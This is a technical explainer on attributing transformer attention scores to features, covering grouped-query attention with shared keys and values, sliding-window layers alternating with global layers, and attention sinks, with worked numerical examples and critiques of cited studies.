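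Inspecting every pair of features doesn't scale. If a hundred features are active at each position, a single attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs, and a token that attends to 131,072 positions has 1.3 billion pairs in each head. Even without a prompt, there are too many possible pairs to list. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) used dictionaries of 24,576 features in GPT-2 Small, which allow about 600 million pairs. To describe one output feature, it first kept the 100 key features that contributed most to that output when attended to, then the 100 query features that best matched each of them, and selected a handful of the resulting 10,000 pairs. This shortlist makes the job manageable, but because it starts with what a head copies, it may miss features that matter only because they keep attention away from other tokens.

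Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a model further so that its heads attended to few positions. In the retrained model, 90% of the attribution could be accounted for with about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions as in ordinary GPT-2, and fewer than a third as many heads. The time to compute a graph dropped from hours to minutes. However, an explanation of the retrained model may not apply to the original.

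### How much of a score the features explain

The expansion is exact because it includes the errors, but an entry that involves an error explains nothing. The unexplained share is larger because both the query and the key have errors. If the features capture 80% of what matters to a head in the query and 80% in the key, feature-feature pairs cover about 64% of the score, and the rest involves an error on at least one side.

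Errors can also hide the preceding step in the computation. On the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues used steering to show that the heads attend to "correct answer" features among the options. However, error nodes obscured the information from other tokens that would have explained how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The best indication of how much is missing in open models comes from a method that doesn't use an autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They choose a property in advance, such as belonging to the category that a prompt asks about. They then collect queries and keys for cases where the property matches and cases where it doesn't, and compute the covariance between queries and keys in each group. Subtracting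 one covariance from the other leaves the directions in which that property affects the attention score.

In heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, each tested category took up a single direction. To check that the heads use these directions, researchers took two keys, such as those for a fruit and an animal, and swapped their components along five of the directions. This moved attention from one item to the other, much more than swapping components along five random directions did. Attention didn't move completely, so the heads must also use something that the five directions miss.

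A second experiment used prompts that described objects in labelled boxes and ended with a question about which box held a particular object. Models find the box partly by its place in the order and partly by the identity of the object. The order took up two or three directions, and the identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either one shifted some of the attention, and swapping both shifted most of it.

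Lee and colleagues then divided the scores themselves into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. The division is exact, like that of Kamath and colleagues, and the remainder has the same role as the error terms. But the division is partly arbitrary, because when the directions for order and identity overlap, the part they share goes to whichever one you remove first. Researchers must also specify the properties beforehand, so the method can confirm a suspicion about a head but can't reveal unexpected behavior like that of the concordance heads.

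Tracing tools have been slow to adopt these methods. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to an image generator but still freezes the attention patterns, leaving their explanation to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

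## Grouped-query attention and shared keys and values

The formulas for QK attribution and head loadings assume that every attention head has its own four matrices. In grouped-query attention (GQA), a head has its own query and output matrices but shares its key and value matrices with other heads in the layer. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) describes GQA as the predominant design in current models. The formulas still hold exactly under sharing, but attributions are harder to test because editing a shared key or value affects several heads at once.

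### Which heads share a key

Suppose a layer has H query heads and G sets of keys and values, called KV heads. Each KV head serves r = H/G query heads. Counting from zero, query head h uses KV head

g = floor(h / r)

where floor means rounding down. With r = 4, query heads 0 to 3 use KV head 0, query heads 4 to 7 use KV head 1, and so on.

Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced grouped-query attention in *GQA* as a compromise between multi-head attention, where every query head has its own KV head, and multi-query attention, where all the query heads in a layer share one. Sharing a single KV head makes generation fast but can lower quality. They converted a large multi-head model, T5 XXL, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then training for another 5% of the original steps. With eight groups, the model scored 47.1 on average across seven tasks, compared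 with 47.2 for the multi-head original and 46.6 for a multi-query version. It took 0.28 seconds per sample, compared with 1.51 for the original and 0.24 for the multi-query version.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, *A Implies B* (2024) and Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, give these head counts for open models they studied:

| Model | Query heads per layer | KV heads per layer | Query heads per KV head |
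|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 7 |

The last column also gives the factor by which the cache shrinks. Llama-3.1-8B has the same dimensions as the illustrative model whose cache took 64 gigabytes at 131,072 tokens, but it has 8 KV heads instead of 32, so its cache takes 16 gigabytes at the same length.

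### Why the attribution stays exact

Write W_Q,h for the query matrix of head h and W_K,g for the key matrix of its group. The attention score is

score_h(i, j) = x_i · (W_Q,hᵀ W_K,g) x_j

The bracket is an ordinary QK matrix. Heads in the same group share a key matrix but have different query matrices, so their QK matrices differ. You can split x_i and x_j into features and multiply out as before, and the terms for each query head add up to its score. Rotary embeddings and normalisation enter as they do in multi-head attention, except that all heads in a group use the same denominator for a normalised key.

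Each head also has its own attention pattern, which it uses to average the shared values. In the notation of Tan and colleagues, the layer joins the averages from all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. This looks as if it mixes the heads, but each head's part of the vector meets only its own slice of the matrix. The result is the same as a sum over heads:

output(i) = sum over h and j of α_h(i, j) × (W_O,h W_V,g) x_j

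Head loadings therefore stay separate. In the earlier example, a head has a loading of 0.8 between two features with activations of 2 and 1. Suppose a second head in its group reads the same value vector with an attention weight of 0.6, and its output slice gives an OV weight of −0.2. Its loading is −0.24, so the two heads push the target in opposite directions even though they copy from one shared value.

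Sharing limits what the heads in a group can do. If the shared value matrix maps a feature's direction to zero, no head in the group can copy that feature. If the shared key matrix maps it to zero, no head in the group can attend to a token because it has that feature.

It also makes one comparison easier. When two heads in a group give the same position different scores, the key can't be the reason, because both heads use the same one. Writing q for a query and k for the shared key,

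score_h(i, j) − score_h′(i, j) = (q_h − q_h′) · k_j

so you only need to compare the queries. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) makes a broader argument of this kind. It studied models that process images and text, and argues that GQA makes them more tractable to interpret because there are fewer keys and values to analyse.

Existing software needs little adjustment for GQA. TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing a model's activations, stores keys and values once per KV head and copies them to the query heads only when it computes attention patterns and outputs, according to *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*. A researcher who asks for the key matrices gets one per query head, so code written for multi-head attention can compute each head's QK matrix without changes. Graphs with frozen attention don't need special treatment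 either, and public graphs already exist for Gemma-2 2B, which uses GQA.

### One key, three reasons to attend

Let the shared key at some position contain two features. Feature A has an activation of 2, and the key matrix maps its direction to (1, 0). Feature B has an activation of 3 and maps to (0, 1). The key is then (2, 3). Three query heads use it:

| Head | Query | From A | From B | Score | Score without A |
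|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

All three heads give the position a score of 6. QK attribution shows that head 0 attends to it because of A, head 1 because of B, and head 2 because of both. You couldn't tell this from the key alone.

To test the explanation for head 0, you could remove A from the shared key. Head 0's score then drops to zero, as predicted, but head 2's score also drops, to 3. If each head has one other position to attend to, with a score of 5, head 0's attention weight on our position falls from 0.73 to 0.01, and head 2's falls from 0.73 to 0.12. If the model's answer changes, you can't tell which head changed it. Editing a shared value has the same problem. In the example with two loadings, removing the source feature from the value removes both the 0.8 and the −0.24.

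The remedy is to give head 0 its own copy of the key and edit only that copy. TransformerLens can do this with an option to "ungroup" key and value heads, listed in its *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*. The software then computes a key and a value for every query head, which uses the memory that sharing had saved. The edit is no more artificial than in multi-head attention. When Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features in the keys of chosen heads, the other heads continued to read the unedited residual stream.

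Queries don't need to be copied, because each head already has its own. Kamath and colleagues edited only queries when they exchanged yellow for red, so their experiment would work the same way on a model with GQA.

A harder problem is that the shared key matrix must pass on every feature that any head in the group responds to. The key doesn't get longer when more heads use it, so features may overlap more. If the key matrix mapped B to (0.3, 0.95) instead of (0, 1), head 0 would get an extra 2.7 from B. QK attribution would measure this contribution correctly, but you couldn't tell from it whether the model uses B to direct this head or whether B interferes with the head because another head in the group needs it.

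### Shared keys in a real circuit

*A Implies B* shows how sharing keys and values complicates experiments on Mistral-7B. The researchers gave the model small logic puzzles, such as "A or B implies C. D implies E", followed by some facts, and asked whether one letter was true or false. They then used activation patching, inserting an activation from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and measured how far the answer moved towards the altered one. A score of 1 means that it moved all the way.

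In one experiment, researchers altered the question and patched the outputs of heads one at a time. This nearly missed heads 24 to 27 of layer 9, which share a KV head. Two of them had only slightly positive scores. Patching all four together had a large effect. The researchers suggest that the other heads in a group can do a similar job and outweigh the patched one.

Patching a key has the opposite problem, because it affects too many heads. When the researchers changed which facts were true and patched keys, only one KV head stood out, in layer 16, with a score of about 0.34. It serves query heads 12 to 15, and the experiment can't distinguish among them. Other experiments pointed to heads 12 and 14. When the researchers patched queries instead, they could single out head 8 of layer 19, with a score of about 0.28.

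The coarser test can also be useful. The researchers swapped the order of the two rules and patched the keys on those tokens. The patch had a clear effect at a KV head in layer 15 whose four query heads had shown little response in the earlier test. The attention patterns of these query heads showed that they do find the relevant rule, but less precisely than the main heads. In a model with GQA, it makes sense to test both single query heads and whole groups.

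### How similar the heads in a group are

If heads in a group usually did the same thing, you could explain the group as one unit. The Mistral circuit offers some evidence that they do. Its 14 heads form seven pairs, each within a single layer. Four of those pairs share a KV head, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. However, one of the four is in the circuit partly because of the group test.

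In a broader comparison, Li and colleagues ran about 50,000 tokens of text through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the size of each head's output at every token, and correlated these sizes between heads. The average correlation strength was 0.360 for two heads in the same group and 0.176 for two heads in different groups of the same layer. A clustering algorithm with no information about the groups placed 79.5% of a group's heads in the same cluster on average, compared with 68.5% for shuffled group labels.

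So the heads in a group are more alike than other heads, but they are far from interchangeable. The measure may also exaggerate how similar their roles are. If a token has a large value vector, every head in the group that attends to it produces a large output, whatever its role. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) likewise notes that its own scores, which rate heads by their contribution to the answer, are correlated within a group because the heads use identical keys and values.

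Heads in different groups can also be similar. *ProxyAttn* (2025) tested whether a few representative heads could predict which parts of a long input the others need. In a Llama model, one representative was enough for all 32 heads. A Qwen model with seven query heads per key needed about four. The researchers suspect that the larger groups are the reason, but the models also differ in other ways. However, Tan and colleagues found that only a few heads in a layer contributed much to the correct answer on a retrieval task, while many others were nearly inactive.

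Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, measured how similar the keys of separate heads are in LLaMA2-7B, which uses multi-head attention and so doesn't force heads to share keys. The keys of different heads at the same token were almost at right angles, and so were the values. But the researchers could rotate them into much closer alignment without changing the model's output. For values, they rotated the value matrix and put the opposite rotation into the output matrix. For keys, they rotated the queries by the same amount, using only rotations that leave rotary embeddings intact. These rotations cancel in the QK and OV matrices, so they don't affect attribution. But because they change how similar the raw keys of two heads look, comparing those keys reveals little about whether the heads use the same information.

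*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by testing whether a linear map can reconstruct one head's vectors from those of others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best five other heads explained 76% of the variance in a head's keys on average. Before training, a single other head explained less than 5%, so the model learns this overlap. Across training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the key matrices within a layer overlapped increasingly, while the value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal. Reconstructing values also hurt accuracy more than reconstructing keys did.

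These results suggest that the keys of different heads would mostly overlap even without sharing, and that sharing values constrains the model more than sharing keys does. For attribution, this means that the OV circuits in a group may differ more from those of a multi-head model than the QK circuits do.

### Does sharing concentrate a circuit in fewer heads?

Venkatesh argues that GQA makes large models easier to interpret because it concentrates each circuit in very few heads. The study compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. It used three tasks:

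- Indirect object identification (IOI): the model reads "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" and should continue with "Mary".
- Induction, with sequences of random tokens.
- Factual recall: the model completes statements such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh ran this task on the facts each model knew and on a smaller set that every model in the family knew.

Venkatesh removed heads one after another, the most damaging first, and counted how many removals it took to reduce performance by 80%. The table gives the counts in order of model size.

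| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | no working circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Factual recall, each model's own facts | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Factual recall, shared facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia appear to be in different units. According to an appendix of the study, removing one KV head in Qwen2.5 removes every query head that uses it. One removal therefore disables 7 of the 14 query heads in a layer of the 0.5B model, 6 of 12 in the 1.5B model and 7 of 28 in the 7B model, but only one query head in Pythia. The lists of top heads fit this reading, because in each Qwen2.5 model the five highest-scoring heads for IOI all share a single KV head, as you would expect if the same intervention were listed five times.

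The results look different when counted in query heads. The order reverses for IOI, which takes 6 or 7 heads in Qwen2.5 and 2 to 5 in Pythia. Induction takes up to 14, 36 and 42 heads in the three Qwen2.5 models, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. Only factual recall still looks more concentrated in Qwen2.5, although Pythia-6.9B needed only four removals on its own facts.

The location of the bottleneck is another reason for doubt. In each of the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the same KV head in layer 0, the first layer, is the bottleneck for both IOI and factual recall. Tracking names in a sentence and recalling a capital city have little in common apart from needing a properly processed input, so the simplest explanation is that removing this KV head damages the model in general.

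Research on early layers makes this plausible. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that the first stage of processing turns raw tokens into representations that reflect their neighbours. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that twelve models assemble multi-token words mostly in the first 6 to 30% of their layers, where a few attention heads pass information from one piece of a word to the next. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found that access to earlier tokens matters far more in the bottom layers than in the top ones. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) examined a small four-layer model and found that zeroing any head in the first layer did severe damage once the model had learned its task.

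Venkatesh removed heads by setting values to zero, which may add to the damage because it can put later layers in a state they never encounter in normal use. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing an activation with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt. Both methods preserve whatever is the same on every prompt, so they remove less of the general processing unrelated to the task.

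As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that zeroing a head isn't always destructive, but not that the first layer's role is specific to the task. A better control would measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text after losing the KV head in layer 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) illustrates why such checks are necessary. In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and one of them was an attention sink, a head that mostly attends to a token with no relevant content.

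The study's text and table also disagree in two places. At one point, the text says that factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B takes eight removals to break, but the table gives one. This matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden change from eight removals in the 0.5B model to one in the 1.5B model. The text also attributes accuracy losses of 97.2% and 92.8% in the larger models to removing one KV head in layer 0, but the table gives those figures for removing all the heads in that layer.

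Even without these problems, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of GQA. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and the factual prompts were formatted differently for each family. Differences in position encoding and training were enough to organise heads differently in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers of 12 heads and no shared keys or values. Li and colleagues measured how closely the activity of heads in these two models followed the connections in the weights, and found the match was strongest in the early layers of Pythia and in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small.

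Results from other models support only half of this contrast. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaced the outputs of the five strongest induction heads in several multi-head models with their averages. This removed 3.6% to 63.7% of the models' gain from repetition, so induction is spread over many heads in these models. But circuits in models with GQA can be spread out too. The logic circuit in Mistral-7B has 14 heads in eight layers. In Gemma-2 2B, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found strong induction heads in four different layers.

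### Matched comparisons

To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would need models that differ only in their number of KV heads. Several groups have made such models, but to measure quality rather than trace circuits. Ainslie and colleagues compared the quality of multi-head, grouped and multi-query versions of T5 XXL. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with different numbers of query and KV heads. Adding query heads improved predictions more than adding the same number of KV heads. This fits the idea that one key can serve several queries well, but it doesn't show how the heads divide the work.

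The conversion by Jin and colleagues would be a good starting point for a circuit study. They rotated the heads of LLaMA2-7B into alignment, then gradually replaced the separate key and value matrices with shared ones during further training. They could remove up to 87.5% of the KV heads with what they consider an acceptable loss of accuracy. Researchers could trace the same behaviour before and after the conversion, removing one query head at a time. To separate the effect of sharing from that of the extra training, they would also need a copy of the original model with the same extra training and all its KV heads.

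## Sliding-window layers alternating with global layers

In grouped-query attention, every head can attend to any earlier token. A sliding window restricts the heads in some layers, called local layers, to the most recent tokens, while heads in the global layers between them can still attend to the whole context. Attribution stays exact under a window, but distant information may now reach a token in several steps, each of which has to be explained separately.

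### The window mask

With a window of w tokens, position i can attend to positions i − w + 1 through i. The window includes the token itself, so a window of 1,024 reaches back 1,023 positions. A mask enforces this limit by setting the score of every position outside the window to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives those positions a weight of exactly zero.

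An edge through a single head is a product that includes the attention weight, so a masked pair of positions has no edge through that head. Freezing the attention patterns loses no information about the mask, because the mask depends only on position and changing a feature can shift attention only within the window. The circuit-tracer library needs no special code for the mask. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, it detaches the finished attention patterns from the computation, and masked pairs already have zero weight in those patterns. QK attribution needs slightly more care, because its formula also produces scores for masked pairs, and the head never uses those scores.

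The sliding-window mask removes most pairs of positions on a long input. At 32,768 tokens, each head in a global layer has 32,768 × 32,769 / 2 pairs, or about 537 million. Each head in a local layer with a window of 1,024 has 524,800 pairs among the first 1,024 positions and 1,024 more for each later position, or about 33 million in total. With a window of 128, the total is about 4.2 million.

### Layer ratios, windows and rotary settings

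The settings below come from the developers' reports: *Gemma 2*, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026).

| Model | Local to global layers | Window in tokens | Rotary embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1:1 | 4,096 | in all layers |
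| Gemma 3 | 5:1 | 1,024 | base 10,000 in local layers, 1 million in global |
| gpt-oss | 1:1 | 128 | in all layers, stretched in global layers for long inputs |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 39 to 9 | 128 | on 64 of 192 coordinates |
| Gemma 4 | 5:1 (4:1 in the smallest) | not stated | base 10,000 in local layers; 1 million and partial in global |
| ZGCM-1 | 27 to 5 | 128 | partial |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3:1 | 2,048 | base 500,000, local layers only |

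Google DeepMind tested ratios of up to seven local layers per global layer and found almost no effect on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In a 2-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token context, the KV cache added 60% to the memory used by the weights when every layer was global. With three local layers per global layer and a window of 1,024 tokens, it added less than 15%.

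The base in the last column determines how slowly the slowest coordinates of a query or key rotate. A full turn takes them roughly 60,000 tokens with a base of 10,000 and roughly 6 million with a base of 1 million. *AdaRoPE* (2026) tested a model on a simplified task, detecting whether a marked token lay within a window, and found that the model relied on slower rotations when the window was wider. This is a reason to treat the two kinds of layer differently. However, the quarter of the rotations that Gemma 4's global layers keep are the faster ones, according to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026). Software for QK attribution has to use the right rotation for each layer, or the contributions will not add up to the score that the model computed.

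Most Gemma 4 models also reuse the keys as values in their global layers, so the QK and OV circuits share a matrix. If that matrix maps a feature to zero, the feature can neither attract attention nor be copied. In their Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues edited keys without changing values. Doing the same in these layers would require a separate copy of the shared vector. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, many layers share cached keys and values with other layers. To explain a head that uses keys from an earlier layer, you would expand the key in terms of the features at that layer.

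In ZGCM-1, the local layers have a gate that multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before the output matrix is applied. Muse Glimmer uses gated attention in every layer. If a gate depends on the input, an attribution graph has to freeze it as well. With the gate frozen, the contributions still add up, but the OV weight between two features depends on the prompt.

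### How information travels further than the window

Suppose a fact appears in a document 10,000 tokens before a question about it. In Gemma 3, one head in a global layer can fetch the fact directly. Local layers alone would need ten hops, because each hop covers at most 1,023 positions and nine hops cover only 9,207. Each hop takes a separate layer, since all heads in a layer read the residual stream as it was before that layer.

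With a window of 128, the same distance of 10,000 tokens would take 79 hops, and some models have fewer layers than that. The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers, 12 of them local, and 12 hops of 127 positions each cover 1,524 positions. The 39 local layers of MiMo-V2-Flash cover 4,953. In both models, a fact 10,000 tokens back therefore has to pass through a global layer.

The fact may also reach the question by a mixed route, in which a local head copies it to a nearby token, such as the full stop at the end of its sentence, and a global head at the question later attends to that full stop. The frozen graph still measures this route correctly. If the source feature has an activation of 2, the local head's attention weight is 0.5, the global head's is 0.8 and the combined OV weight is 0.5, the route contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

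However, in a graph built on transcoders, this contribution can be part of a single edge from the fact to the answer, because edges sum over chains of heads. The full stop may not appear in the graph, so a reader could easily conclude that a head at the question attended directly to the fact. To explain the attention, you need to know why the global head attended to the full stop, which feature in the key caused this, and why the local head earlier attended to the fact. A ten-hop route has ten attention steps to explain in this way.

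The question can't explain the earlier choices, because attention runs only backwards and the full stop comes before the question. The features in the local head's query must reflect something more general, such as the end of a sentence. This also suggests that long chains of local hops are a poor way to carry arbitrary details, because every token along the way would have to pass on facts that might never be needed.

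Luger and colleagues traced a two-step case of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a text about a trip to Zambia. One head attended from the token "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote Zambia features at "a". A later head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", and QK attribution showed that a Zambia feature there contributed to the score. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits their view that the later head responds to a mismatch between countries. The attention pattern alone would have been misleading, because the token "a" itself has nothing to do with Zambia. The example doesn't show whether the model uses windows, but the same two questions arise whenever a local layer writes information at a token that a global layer later attends to.

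### Path counts and graph size

A sliding window reduces the number of routes between distant tokens but still leaves too many for anyone to inspect. If two tokens are 10,000 positions apart, a route through two global layers can stop at any of 10,001 positions, including those of the two tokens. If the earlier layer is local with a window of 1,024, the route can stop at only 1,024 positions. The number doesn't change for tokens within the same window.

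The number of possible routes rises again with longer chains. Ten local hops of at most 1,023 positions each can cover 10,000 positions in about 6 × 10¹⁵ ways, before counting the choice of head at each hop. The usual backward pass adds up all these routes without listing them, so the edge weight is still exact. But identifying which tokens relayed the information would require separating that sum into its parts.

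The checkpointing approach of Kamath and colleagues draws edges only between adjacent layers, so it would make the relays visible. A ten-hop chain would add features at nine intermediate tokens to the graph. But if a fact travels through hundreds of tokens and each carries a little of it, each node may fall below the pruning threshold even though together they matter.

The window doesn't reduce the number of nodes, because every token still has its own active features. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B with 48 active features per layer, or 1,632 per token. A prompt of 1,025 tokens, the shortest on which a 1,024-token window masks anything, would have about 1.7 million active features. For comparison, *CodeCircuit* (2026), which used attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B to judge whether generated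 code was correct, kept at most 8,192 features per graph.

### Attention sinks and learned sink terms

The softmax makes a head distribute all of its attention even when no token is useful. In that case, many heads attend to an attention sink, often the first token, whose value has little effect on the output. A local layer can no longer attend to the first token once the text is longer than the window.

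Suppose a head has a window of 128 tokens. The first token in the window has a score of 8, and the other 127 have scores of 0. The exponential of 8 is about 2,981, so the first token gets about 96% of the attention. One token later, it is outside the window. The 128 tokens now in the window all have scores of 0, so each gets 1/128 of the attention, about 24 times what a token with that score got before. The head's output changes from roughly the value of the first token to the average of the values in the window.

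In the frozen graph, many weak edges from the tokens in the window replace one strong edge from the first token. Both graphs are exact, but edges from the first token in a short prompt may be absent in a long one. We also can't use a short prompt to find which tokens the local heads use as sinks once the first token is outside the window.

Some models provide a sink that doesn't depend on any token. In gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash, each head has a learned number s, which enters only the denominator of the softmax:

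α(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (exp(s) + sum over k of exp(score(i, k)))

The sum runs over the positions inside the window, or over all earlier positions in a global layer. The attention weights on tokens now add up to less than one, and the rest goes to the sink, which has no value vector. If s is 8 in the example above and all 128 tokens have scores of 0, the tokens together get about 4% of the attention however long the text is, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

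A learned sink doesn't complicate a frozen graph, because the attention weights are still constants and the sink contributes nothing to the output, so it needs no node. But it changes how to read a QK attribution. In vanilla attention, pairing a query feature with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the pattern unchanged. With a sink, the pairing raises every token's score but not the sink's score s, so attention moves from the sink to the tokens. *Heads of Security* (2026) makes this point about gpt-oss while deriving a defence against malicious instructions in prompts. If the tokens and the sink each have half of the attention, adding 1 to every token's score raises the tokens' share to 73%.

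Query features can therefore switch a whole head on or off. Within a given model, s is the same on every input, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes, so the sink's share changes only when the token scores change. A list of the feature pairs behind a token's score is incomplete without s, because a token with a high score may still get little attention if the sink's score is higher.

Xiaomi found that learned sinks clearly improved quality. It trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that differed only in their attention. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the version with only global layers scored 57.3. A hybrid with a window of 128 tokens scored 54.9 without learned sinks and 58.3 with them.

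But learned sinks don't fully replace the first token as an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that heads in gpt-oss 20B still attend strongly to the first token, especially in the middle layers. It suggests that the model uses the first token's value to add a constant to the residual stream, which a learned sink can't do because it has no value vector. The strength of the first-token sink alternates from layer to layer. The paper suggests that sliding windows may cause this, since heads in local layers often can't reach the first token.

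*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found that a local layer can affect the sinks of later global layers, an influence that a frozen graph would miss. The study shifted the hidden state at layer 10 of a gpt-oss model, a local layer, along a direction chosen in advance, then measured sink strength in global layers 11, 13 and 15. Across 30 new prompts, sink strength in those global layers differed by an average of 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.050 to 0.063) between shifts towards stronger sinks and shifts towards weaker ones. Sink strength in layer 10 itself didn't change. In a pilot, the same kind of shift had a small effect at layer 9, which is global, and almost none at layer 8, which is local, so the effect isn't a general property of local layers.

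### What local and global layers do

The best direct evidence on how the two kinds of layer divide the work comes from small models. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained models of up to 0.66 billion parameters that alternated global layers one to one with layers that need less compute. In some models, these were sliding-window layers with a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In others, they were recurrent layers, which compress all the tokens so far into a fixed-size state.

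In models of about 0.2 billion parameters, the researchers limited either the global layers or the sliding-window or recurrent layers to about 2,048 tokens while the model was running. Limiting the global layers made predictions that depend on long contexts much worse in every model, while limiting the other layers made little difference. The second result was guaranteed for the sliding-window models because their windows were already no longer than 2,048 tokens. It is informative only for the recurrent layers, which could have carried information further but apparently didn't.

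They also hid a piece of information in a long text and trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify it from the hidden state of the final token. Accuracy rose almost only at global layers in the middle of the model, which is good evidence that global layers bring the information to the final token. But they didn't apply the classifier to the tokens near the hidden information, so it couldn't detect whether local layers first put that information into a form a global head could retrieve.

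The window size also affected how the global layers learned. Qiao and colleagues picked out the two heads that best retrieved the hidden information and followed them through training. In the model with a window of 2,048, these heads took longer to focus on the right token. They argue that a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the global layers get little training in using tokens further back. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the influence of earlier tokens on a prediction falls to a flat baseline beyond about 2,048 tokens.

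Xiaomi's larger models fit this account. On MRCR, a long-context retrieval test, the model with only global layers scored 32.5, the hybrid with a window of 128 scored 34.4 and the hybrid with a window of 512 scored 19.6. Xiaomi proposes that a small window forces the layers to divide the work cleanly, with local layers handling nearby text and global layers handling the rest. Neither group examined individual heads in the sliding-window models with public transcoders, so it is still a guess that the heads of Gemma 3 or gpt-oss divide the work in the same way.

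Local layers can also supply information about position. Muse Glimmer's global layers have no rotary embeddings and rely on the local layers for this information. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) shows how this can work in an untrained model with windows of 128 tokens. A local layer's outputs are more similar at nearby positions than at distant ones because nearby windows overlap, and this gives later global heads a bias towards recent tokens. If each head averages its window, two positions 32 tokens apart average 96 of the same tokens, while two positions more than 127 apart share none. The effect stays as strong when the text gets longer, whereas it fades with global layers alone.

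Without rotary embeddings, a global layer's preference for recent tokens comes from content that the local layers have written into the residual streams at the query and key positions, rather than from a rotation between the query and key. QK attribution would therefore assign this preference to ordinary feature pairs, or to biases and errors if the autoencoder has no features for it. Removing rotary embeddings from the global layers can also improve retrieval. In Qiao and colleagues' largest model, it raised the average score on retrieval tasks with 16,000 tokens from 65.9 to 82.3.

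### Short prompts and long windows

If a prompt fits within the window, a local layer computes exactly what it would compute without one. The window first has an effect at 129 tokens for gpt-oss, 1,025 for a Gemma 3 model with the reported window, and 4,097 for Gemma 2.

Graphs of Gemma models have used prompts well below these lengths. *CodeCircuit* skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, which in ordinary text or code is far less than Gemma 2's window of 4,096 tokens. Yang and colleagues' graphs of Gemma-3-4B used one image, which takes up 256 tokens, and a short text. Their transcoders were also trained on longer inputs, including texts of 2,048 tokens, so the features aren't limited to prompts that fit in that model's window.

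*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the largest public set of features for a local-global model, has the same gap in its tests. It includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. The paper compares cross-layer with per-layer transcoders using attribution graphs of Gemma 3 1B for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". The cross-layer version needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on the output. The prompt has only a handful of tokens, so every local layer could attend to all of it.

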